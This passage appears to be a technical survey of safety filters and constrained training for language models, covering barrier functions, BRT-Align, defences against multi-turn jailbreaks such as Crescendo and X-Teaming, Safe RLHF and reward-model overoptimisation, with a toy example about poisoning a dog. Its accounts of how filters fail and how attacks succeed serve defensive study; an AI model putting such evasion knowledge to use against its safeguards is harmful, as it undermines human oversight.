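Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog. The threshold τ is 0.5, and before the answer begins, the harmfulness score is 0.10. To keep the example small, the model chooses between two openings and then between two endings:

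- "Here is what you need:" (probability 0.4, score 0.05)
  - a list of poisons (probability 0.7, score 0.90)
  - a list of places to hide bait (probability 0.3, score 0.70)
- "Poisoning a dog is" (probability 0.6, score 0.30)
  - "a crime. Talk to your neighbour." (probability 0.8, score 0.10)
  - "easy", followed by instructions (probability 0.2, score 0.80)

"Here is what you need:" has the lower score because it contains no alarming words, but both of its endings exceed the threshold, so it has no acceptable continuation.

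A token filter like Miyaoka and Inoue's picks the wrong opening here. The barrier value b starts at 0.40, so with a retention factor γ of 0.9, the next value must be at least 0.36. The filter therefore allows "Here is what you need:" (0.45) and blocks "Poisoning a dog is" (0.20), but the opening it allows has no permitted ending. With γ at 0, the filter allows both openings and is left with no permitted ending 40% of the time. Checking three tokens ahead, as in Miyaoka and Inoue's extended version, helps only if the harm appears within those three tokens.

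### Expected and worst-case values

A look-ahead value scores a prefix by what may follow it. To compute one, start at the endings and work backwards. The expected look-ahead value E of a finished answer is its harmfulness score. For an unfinished text x, it is the average over the next tokens t:

E(x) = Σ P(t) · E(x + t)

For "Here is what you need:", this gives 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.84.

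The worst-case look-ahead value W is the highest score that the text has now or could reach later:

W(x) = max(r(x), largest W(x + t))

A language model gives almost every token some probability, so W would be high for nearly any prefix. It becomes more useful if a filter may choose the branch. Let V be the lowest barrier value along the best path that the filter can choose:

V(x) = min(b(x), largest V(x + t))

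| Text so far | Score now | Expected value E | Worst case W | Best achievable V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "Here is what you need:" | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| "Poisoning a dog is" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both E and V rank the openings correctly, but the risk can be high even when an average is below the threshold. At the start, E is 0.48, just under the threshold, although 52% of the possible answers end above it.

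A text can satisfy the constraint now and still be unsafe, like the car that can no longer stop before the wall. A true safe set contains only the texts with some continuation that stays under the threshold, that is, those with V of zero or more. It excludes "Here is what you need:" because no continuation of that text stays under the threshold.

Using V also ensures that every unfinished text in the safe set has at least one permitted next token. V(x) is the smaller of b(x) and the largest V that adding one token can produce, so at least one token leads to a V no lower than V(x). That token satisfies the barrier condition for every γ from 0 to 1. V is therefore a control barrier function by construction, whereas b on its own may not be.

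Control engineers call this kind of calculation reachability analysis. Nobody can run it exactly on real text because there are too many possible continuations, so researchers train a network to predict the result.

### Filtering by the chance of a safe ending

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the language model's hidden states to predict an expected value, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues unaided. The filter permits only tokens after which this predicted probability is at least a threshold c.

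In the example, the probability of a safe ending is 0 after "Here is what you need:" and 0.8 after "Poisoning a dog is". With c set to 0.5, the filter selects the second opening and then its harmless ending.

With exact probabilities, a dead end is possible only at the first token. A prefix's probability of a safe ending is the average of the probabilities after each possible next token, so if it is at or above c, at least one next token must keep it at or above c. With learned estimates, there may be no such token, so the program draws a limited number of candidates and takes the best one if none passes.

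The method's main attraction is a limit on unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to answers that would have been safe anyway. The proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − p)/p, where p is the current probability of a safe ending:

1. Among answers that end safely, these odds do not rise on average as the text grows.
2. A nonnegative quantity with this property reaches L times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/L.
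3. The filter intervenes only when p falls below c, so the odds must first exceed (1 − c)/c.

If a prompt gets a safe answer 90% of the time, the odds of an unsafe answer start at 0.11. With c at 0.5, those odds must rise ninefold to trigger the filter, so the filter changes at most 11% of the safe answers. With c at 0.2, the limit is 2.8%. This proof also assumes exact probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues instead chose c using a separate set of safe answers, and the measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the target.

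They tested the method with three language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5% on the HH-RLHF dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails. But the settings in that comparison were not very selective, since they allowed the filter to change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the safe answers respectively. The same Llama model labelled the training answers and judged the results.

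Adding random noise to the predicted probabilities did little damage. Even when the noise was twice as large as the probabilities' normal variation within an answer, 87.5% to 94.5% of answers were harmless. However, random noise doesn't test what happens when attackers find prompts on which the prediction is consistently wrong.

### BRT-Align

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) predict the worst moment of an answer instead of its average outcome. A backward reachable tube (BRT) is the set of states that lead to failure at some later time.

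Their barrier value is 0.5 minus the score from a classifier of offensive language. A network reads the hidden state z at layer 20 and learns this recursion:

V(z now) = min(b(z now), V(z next))

BRT-Align assumes greedy selection, so each prompt has exactly one continuation, and "worst case" means the worst moment on that most probable path. In the dog example, the path is "Poisoning a dog is a crime", with a V of 0.20. BRT-Align would therefore give no warning at the start, even though more than half of sampled answers would be harmful.

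The network predicts what happens without steering, so a negative V means that the model is heading for offensive text that steering might still prevent. When V falls to a chosen cut-off or below, BRT-Align tries random shifts of the hidden state within a fixed radius and applies the one with the highest V. Otherwise it leaves the hidden state unchanged.

The procedure searches for the shift that gives the highest V, not the smallest shift, although Karnik and Bansal describe these shifts as minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B, the radius was 100 and the longest hidden state at that layer had a length of 80, so a shift could be larger than the state it was meant to correct.

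When used to warn of offensive answers from Llama2-7B, the network flagged 98.5% of the answers that turned offensive and 25% of the harmless ones. About 14% of that model's answers to BeaverTails prompts were offensive, so if the same error rates apply there, roughly six in ten warnings would be false. A simpler variant, which gives every state the barrier value of the finished answer, flagged 96% of the offensive answers with a false alarm rate of 16%.

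The paper says that warnings come 7 to 10 tokens before the harm, on average. It supports this with the position of the first flagged token, which ranged from about the 7th to the 12th across the five models, but lead time also depends on where the offensive text begins. In one example, the network did give advance warning, flagging a story about a footballer well before a stranger insults him.

The steering test used prompts from BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety, but the network had been trained only on BeaverTails. The table covers prompts that got an offensive answer without steering and shows the share that got an inoffensive answer with steering. SAP is the safety polytope method by Chen and colleagues, and RE-Control follows the gradient of a learned value.

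| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% |

BRT-Align did best on every model and was faster than both alternatives. But on the full set of prompts, the share of offensive answers from gpt-oss-20b fell only from 1.9% to 1.7%. The drop should be much larger if steering repairs two-thirds of the offensive answers, so steering may have made some harmless answers offensive. However, the full-set figures come from a single training run.

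As with CARE and BarrierSteer, the method was trained and evaluated with the same classifier, which here scored only offensive language. In one published success, steering replaced a violent passage with a question about how it would feel to be "a 5000mm snowstorm".

### Barriers for whole conversations

The user partly controls where a conversation goes, so an attacker can ask a series of harmless-looking questions that lead the chatbot towards a harmful answer. This is called a multi-turn jailbreak. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) designed the neural barrier function to guard against these attacks in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*.

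The state is a vector that summarises the conversation. It starts at zero, and a network updates it after each user message:

new state = f(old state, embedding of the message)

Another network predicts the embedding of the chatbot's reply from the new state. The actual reply never enters the state, so the same messages give the same state whether the chatbot refused or complied. The filter can therefore act before the chatbot replies, but it can also miss an unexpected answer.

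A third network, the safety predictor, estimates how a judge would label the next reply. Its margin is the probability of the most likely safe label minus the probability of the unsafe label. The barrier value of a state is the lowest margin over all plausible next messages, minus a required safety margin ε:

b(state) = smallest margin over next messages − ε

Suppose the chatbot has just explained which foods are toxic to dogs. If the user next asks about symptoms, the probabilities might be 0.7 for the most likely safe label and 0.1 for unsafe, so the margin is 0.6. If the user instead asks how to hide the food in a treat, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.6, so the margin is −0.3. With ε at zero, b is −0.3, so the state is outside the safe set even though the conversation has been harmless so far.

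Hu, Robey and Liu prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the state is in the safe set and every plausible next message leads to another safe state. Nobody can list all plausible messages. For training, they therefore assume that the recorded attack messages were already the worst ones possible, both for the current turn and for the next. The training loss then has four parts, which penalise:

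- wrong predictions of the replies
- wrong safety labels
- states on the wrong side of the barrier
- early turns whose next turn falls outside the safe set

The filter blocks a message before it reaches the chatbot if the predictor forecasts a harmful reply. The guarantee covers the learned model of the conversation, and its central assumption fails if an attacker finds a worse message than those in the training data.

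In the journal version, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) report stronger protection against multi-turn attacks than safety training, prompt-based defences and lightweight guard models, with a better balance between safety, helpfulness and over-refusal. An outside test was less favourable. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used the filter to protect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against seven kinds of attack, each with 120 harmful goals:

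| Attack | Success without defence | Success with the neural barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% |

The filter nearly stopped ICON, which hides a request inside an authoritative-looking framework, but had little effect on X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door still succeeded in most cases, even though they escalate gradually and the method was designed to catch that kind of drift. The filter also reduced full compliance with harmless prompts from 93.2% to 82.5% on the PHTest benchmark, though it hardly changed the result on XSTest.

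Miah and colleagues tested the barrier function as a competitor to their own defence, TRACE. TRACE trains the chatbot to look for signs of manipulation and weigh an innocent reading of the conversation against a hostile one before it replies. It reduced the average attack success rate to 14.5%, but its training data included five of the seven attacks. The comparison is fairer on the other two, where TRACE allowed 20.0% of Foot-in-the-Door attacks and 19.2% of AMA attacks, still fewer than the barrier function did.

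### Replacing a risky action

When a filter stops an answer, the unfinished text is usually harmless, but stopping may not be safe when a language model controls something. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car speeding toward an obstacle, where an AI system that refuses to steer can cause the crash.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, predicts the best achievable V, as in the dog example, but for actions instead of tokens. The barrier value measures an outcome in the world, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. This follows the idea of Bajcsy and Fisac, both co-authors, of defining failure by what happens to people. The guardrail learns by trial and error in a simulator. It estimates V for each possible action, and if the proposed action has a negative value, it substitutes the action with the highest value.

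The main test was a simulated car that must pass obstacles without leaving the road. A text describes the scene, and the model answers by choosing left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, and first let each system make every steering decision:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the exact simulator state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
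| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The gap between ReGuard and the policy trained on a language model's judgement comes mostly from the training signal. The same kind of policy reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it was trained on the actions the best guardrail would take. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o are little evidence about current models, particularly since GPT-5 was allowed little reasoning.

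ReGuard was too optimistic about its ability to recover. Of the actions after which its own recovery failed, it recognised only 56% as unsafe.

A second test let other language models drive and used ReGuard only when it predicted danger. The baseline was a guard model trained to recognise whether the next action would cause a crash. That guard stopped the simulation, so it rarely failed but reached the goal no more often than the unprotected driver. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because a warning one step before a crash comes too late to steer away. This result is the paper's clearest evidence for predicting further ahead.

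The shopping test is much weaker. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without any training for the task. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B succeeded with five.

In the last test, ReGuard gave written advice to a driver simulated by another language model. This raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that acted only on advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the action in capitals. Pandya and colleagues had put the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not its ability to choose the right action.

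### What look-ahead costs

Every look-ahead value depends on a model of what happens next. For a single answer, the language model itself can be that model, because researchers can let it finish many answers and score them. The learned value then applies to that language model and that way of selecting tokens. A conversation also requires a model of the user, and an action requires a model of the world. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many applications have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes. Their results also varied greatly with the choice of simulated user. With ReGuard's advice, one of their two simulated drivers still failed 25.4% of the time and the other 57.1%.

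Errors can also grow with the horizon. Suppose the network makes an error of at most 0.01 at each step of the backward recursion. Taking a minimum or maximum doesn't enlarge an error, but each step can add its own error to the one carried back from the step after it. Over 40 steps, the total can reach 0.40, as large as the barrier value at the start of the dog example.

The errors can also be biased in one direction. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a recursion that takes a maximum tends to overlook danger. A recursion that takes a minimum tends to raise false alarms, because the lowest estimate tends to be too low. This fits ReGuard's overconfidence in its recovery and the higher false-alarm rate of BRT-Align's recursive version, though both could have other causes.

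Both methods train with a discount, which reduces the influence of later steps. This helps the training converge and limits how far errors build up, but it also shortens the warning. BRT-Align uses a discount factor of 0.99:

V(now) = 0.01 · b(now) + 0.99 · min(b(now), V(next))

Suppose b stays at 0.4 and then drops to −0.5 at the last token. With n tokens to go, V is 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.99^n, which is negative only for the last 80 tokens before the drop. With the cut-off at zero, even a perfectly trained network would give no earlier warning. A cut-off of 0.3, which Karnik and Bansal chose for Qwen2-1.5B, extends the warning to 218 tokens. However, the filter then also steers harmless text whenever b falls to 0.3 or below.

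Early in a conversation, there may be little sign of an attack. TRACE found signs of manipulation in only 4% of attacks at the first message and in 85% by the seventh. A filter that scored only the first message would have almost no basis for distinguishing attackers from other users.

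## Harmfulness limits imposed during training

A developer can use a harmfulness score during training, rather than to filter outputs, so that the model itself learns to write fewer harmful answers. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward.

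### Separate scores for help and harm

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the request better but a refusal is safer, so a rater who must pick the better answer has to decide for themselves which matters more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They agreed more often when ranking helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (67%) separately than when giving a combined ranking (62%).

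The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which is a harmfulness score on an unlimited scale, with zero as the intended boundary between safe and unsafe. For a pair in which the first answer is the more harmful, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁·C₁) − log σ(s₂·C₂)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Suppose the first answer is unsafe with a cost of 2, and the second is safe with a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for the unsafe answer and 0.31 for the safe one. The comparison term orders the answers but depends only on the difference between their costs, so the label terms are needed to fix where zero lies. If both costs rise by 2, the comparison term stays the same, but the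 label term for the safe answer rises to 1.31.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues first write the limit for individual answers, requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They then relax it to a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe:

maximise mean reward, subject to mean cost ≤ τ

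Training combines the two models' outputs, reward R and cost C, into one score for each answer, R − λ·C. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the mean cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2.5 and the refusal 2, so training favours the harmful answer. If the mean cost is still over the limit, λ keeps rising. Once λ reaches 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal 3, so training favours the refusal.

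Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the final model, Beaver-v3, more helpful. Each round brought new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had used to attack the model, so the drop reflects the whole procedure, not just the constraint. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 gives better evidence for the multiplier, which is an adjustable weight. Very low and very high fixed weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged that even the middle values of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the multiplier did.

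The method is expensive. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer has to train a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. Chen and colleagues, who developed SaP, object to the cost of relabelling data and retraining. A developer can change a filter's threshold in seconds, but setting a new limit with this method requires another training run.

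### Fixed penalties

Later work has kept the constrained objective and changed how training enforces it. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the multiplier but does not fit a reward model, and it proves that its method converges. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the original published reward and cost models as a test case, fine-tuning a language model with only 70 million parameters.

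Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise mean reward − λ · max(mean cost − τ, 0)

Under this objective, the best model's mean cost can exceed the limit by at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ. The best model must score at least as well as any model that respects the limit and so incurs no penalty. Its penalty can't exceed what it gains in mean reward, and that gain can't exceed the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and λ is 100, the excess is at most 0.1. Pandit and colleagues state the bound using the largest absolute reward, which is enough if rewards are never negative. If rewards run from −10 to 10, the range is 20 and the bound doubles. The argument applies only to an exact optimum, which training a large network can't be expected to reach, and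 in practice Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial.

They also criticise the cost model of Dai and colleagues. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero just because the other answers are even safer. However, in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair contributes one comparison term and two label terms, so the comparisons do not outnumber the label terms.

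Pandit and colleagues also complain that the older cost model reacts to keywords, and this complaint has better support. The model rated this answer as unsafe: "You can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick; call a locksmith or wait." On 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF, it marked only 94 as safe and flagged over 600 that human experts considered safe. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data, so the result may partly depend on how Pandit and colleagues converted costs into labels of safe or unsafe.

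Pandit and colleagues trained their replacement cost model as a plain classifier on 2,500 labelled examples. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their language model beat Safe RLHF 59.5% of the time on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. It gave safe answers to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, against 22 for Safe RLHF, but they used their own cost model to judge safety. They changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a plain classifier to set costs, and it reduced harm much less than their combined loss.

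### Logarithmic barriers

Optimisation researchers use the word "barrier" for something different from a control barrier function. A control barrier function restricts each step that a system takes, while a logarithmic barrier is a term in the training objective:

maximise mean reward + η · log(τ − mean cost)

The difference τ − mean cost is the margin, or the average barrier value. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound. The push towards lower cost is η divided by the margin:

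| Margin | Push from a fixed penalty, λ = 5 | Push from a logarithmic barrier, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 5 | undefined |

A fixed penalty has no effect until the model exceeds the limit. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) explains that training with such penalties often settles on a solution slightly outside the limit, and it uses a barrier for that reason. A multiplier also acts late, because it rises only in response to a violation.

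The last row shows the barrier's first weakness, which is that training must start from a model already within the limit, because a negative margin has no logarithm. Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, might not be within it, in which case a developer would first have to make the model safer by another method.

The second weakness is noise, which makes the barrier least reliable near the edge, where it matters most. A developer can only estimate the mean cost from a sample of answers, so the estimated margin may be wrong. If the true margin is 1, an error of 0.04 changes the push from 0.1 to 0.096 or 0.104. If the true margin is 0.05, the same error changes the push from 2 to 1.1 or 10.

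*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a logarithmic barrier to a language model using ZO-LBPG, a method designed to control this noise. ZO-LBPG subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin, so that mistakes usually make the barrier's push away from the limit too strong rather than too weak. It estimates the slopes by shifting the model's parameters slightly in random directions and having judges compare the answers before and after. It then limits each update to removing at most half of the margin. Under the theorem's conditions, every model tested during training, including the shifted ones, stays within the limit with high probability.

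The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with only eight trainable parameters and simulated judges based on the Beaver reward and cost models. Helpfulness started at 2.39:

| Method | Final helpfulness | Training steps that broke the limit | Worst estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic barrier | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |
| Multiplier | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

The barrier kept harmfulness within the limit in this experiment, but the multiplier method produced the more helpful model. Even the multiplier's training steps that stayed within the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, and a developer who tests a model before release could pick one of those. The barrier has an advantage when people use the intermediate models, for instance if a company keeps training a chatbot on live conversations.

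The number of judgements is a bigger obstacle. With the stated batch sizes, 300 training steps need about 157 million yes-or-no judgements, which only simulated judges can provide. One term in the paper's bound grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so the method is far from practical for ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts millions of parameters.

### When a safe average hides harmful answers

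Multipliers, fixed penalties and logarithmic barriers all limit the mean cost here. Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of +10. The mean is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45, so the model meets a limit of zero even though 5% of its answers are seriously harmful.

With these scores, up to 9% of answers could be harmful before the mean reached zero. If the harmless answers became blander and their score fell to −5, the permitted share would rise to a third, although the extra blandness would make nobody safer. The harmful answers could also be concentrated in one topic. If 5% of prompts ask about weapons, the model could answer all of them in full and still meet the limit.

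Scores between 0 and 1, like those of Pandit and colleagues' classifier, reduce the problem because a harmless answer can't score below zero. If the mean is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of answers can score 0.5 or higher, which is still a lot. Pandit and colleagues say that their method limits expected harm, not the harm of each answer, and argue that limiting the worst case would make training brittle.

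Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely but can't normally make it impossible, because nearly every token keeps some probability. Strictly limiting the harmfulness of each answer therefore requires some control over which tokens the system selects.

### Testing the average with high confidence

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but add a test of whether the trained model meets it. They set aside some prompts before training. During training, they apply a stricter limit, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost. They then compute an upper confidence bound from the model's answers to the reserved prompts:

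upper bound = sample mean + t · (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

In the example with a mean of −0.45, the standard deviation is about 2.4. With 25 test answers and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the mean is +0.18 and the model fails. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.40 and the model passes even though 5% of its answers are still seriously harmful, because more data only reduces uncertainty about the average.

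The proof assumes independent samples and a normally distributed sample mean, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which attackers will not do. The stated confidence no longer holds if a developer retrains and retests on the same reserved prompts until a model passes.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, so the data do not determine where zero lies. Showing with high confidence that a language model meets a limit of zero therefore does not establish how many of its answers are harmful.

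In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, every candidate passed the test and none broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. These results are only just enough to support the method's guarantee of a failure rate of at most 10%. They also provide little evidence about whether the test would catch a bad model, since it never had to reject one. In single trials, the method met stricter limits of −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed both. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers for 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29, with 25 ties.

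### A running budget for each answer

InferenceGuard limits the total cost of each answer while the model writes it, so the language model needs no retraining. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives every answer a safety budget and subtracts costs as the text grows. Ignoring the discounting of later costs, an answer with a budget of 10 and successive costs of 2, 0 and 5 has 3 left. A further cost of 4 would exceed what remains, so the objective would give the answer an infinite penalty.

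Costs can't be negative in this scheme, so harmless text never earns back any budget, and one harmless answer can't compensate for another harmful one. (The cost model of Dai and colleagues gives safe answers negative values, so a developer would have to clip or shift them first.)

The theorem holds because a policy with even a tiny chance of overspending has an infinite expected penalty. Any policy with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the system finds the best one.

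In practice, InferenceGuard's search is approximate. It generates several short blocks of text and keeps the best. A small critic network uses the hidden states to predict whether each continuation will finish within the budget and how helpful it will be. Blocks predicted to exceed the budget get a large but finite penalty. If all the blocks fail, the system avoids repeating the same tokens in the same positions.

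With control during generation, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF stayed within a budget of 10, as did all answers from Beaver-v3, which had already gone through Safe RLHF. The theorem gives a probability of one. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, presumably fell short of it because the critic makes mistakes and the search tries only a limited number of blocks.

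The same tests show the difference between the two kinds of limit. Ji and colleagues adapted several competing methods by adding a multiplier, and some reached a reasonable average cost, but all of them still produced answers that exceeded the budget. A limit on the total also has a drawback, because a system can stay within it by saying less. One competing method, ARGS, stayed safe mostly by giving very short, unhelpful answers. Ji and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and leave open whether their guarantee extends to them.

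## How far a limit on the score limits actual harm

InferenceGuard's theorem, like the theorems about control barrier functions, concerns a number that a trained model produces. Anyone who wants to know whether people will be safer has to check two separate claims:

1. Every output has a harmfulness score r(x) at or below the threshold τ.
2. Texts with a score at or below τ are rarely harmful.

A proof about a filter can establish the first claim. The second depends on the classifier and the texts it scores, so only labelled data can support it. Tran and colleagues make BarrierSteer's guarantees conditional on this second claim. Even labelled data measures harm imperfectly, because raters disagree about harm and rarely learn what a reader did with a text. The examples below assume that every text has a correct label.

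### The same filter on different drafts

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones, and a filter blocks whatever the classifier flags. For 100,000 drafts, the results depend heavily on how many were harmful to begin with:

| Harmful share of drafts | Harmful texts that pass | Harmless texts that pass | Harmful share of passed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 94,050 | 0.1% |
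| 10% | 1,000 | 85,500 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 47,500 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 9,500 | 49% |

The first claim holds in every row, since each passed text has a score at or below τ. The second holds in the top row and fails badly in the bottom one. The filter's effect is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of harm after filtering = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The factor here is 0.10/0.95, so the filter divides the odds of harm by 9.5. It lowers odds of 1 to 99 to about 1 to 940, but it lowers odds of 9 to 1 only to roughly even.

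The top row might describe everyday use, and the bottom row a model whose safety training an attacker has bypassed. A developer who reports that only 0.1% of passed texts are harmful in everyday use has therefore said little about what happens under attack.

The amount of harm also depends on what the system does after it blocks a draft. In the bottom row, if the system refuses at that point, 9% of requests end in a harmful answer. If it keeps drawing new drafts until one passes, and each draw has the same chances, every request gets an answer and 49% of the answers are harmful.

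### Why enforcement weakens the second claim

Redrawing is a mild case of a more general problem. Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on texts selected without using its scores. Once a system enforces a limit on the score, the scores affect which texts the system outputs, and the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

Suppose a model under attack would give the same dangerous instructions in one of three wordings, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and harmfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With τ at 0.5, the classifier correctly flags the first two, so it is right 90% of the time. A filter that blocks those two and rescales the remaining probabilities will always produce the third, so the same classifier will be wrong about every output. If the model also gave some probability to a refusal, some outputs would be harmless, but the third wording would still be more common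 than without the filter.

Steering is a more direct search for low scores. Training can go even further because it repeats the search over many updates and stores the results in the model's parameters.

### How far a learned score can be pushed

The classic measurements of this effect concern reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could see when the answers stopped improving even though the learned score kept rising.

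The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. They fitted the gold score with this formula:

gold score = d · (a − c·d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and original models, and a and c are constants that depend on the learned reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants a = 1 and c = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results for n as high as 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar formula that includes a logarithm.

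Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the reward model's errors noticeably more.

Simple random error in the learned score can't explain these results. If the learned score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equal in variance, answers that scored 4 points above average would have true scores only 2 points above average, on average. The learned score would overstate the improvement, but raising it would still improve the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was not normally distributed or something other than noise was involved, such as a relationship between the two scores that doesn't hold at the extremes.

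*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left open exactly how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true improvement that M comparisons can support:

improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

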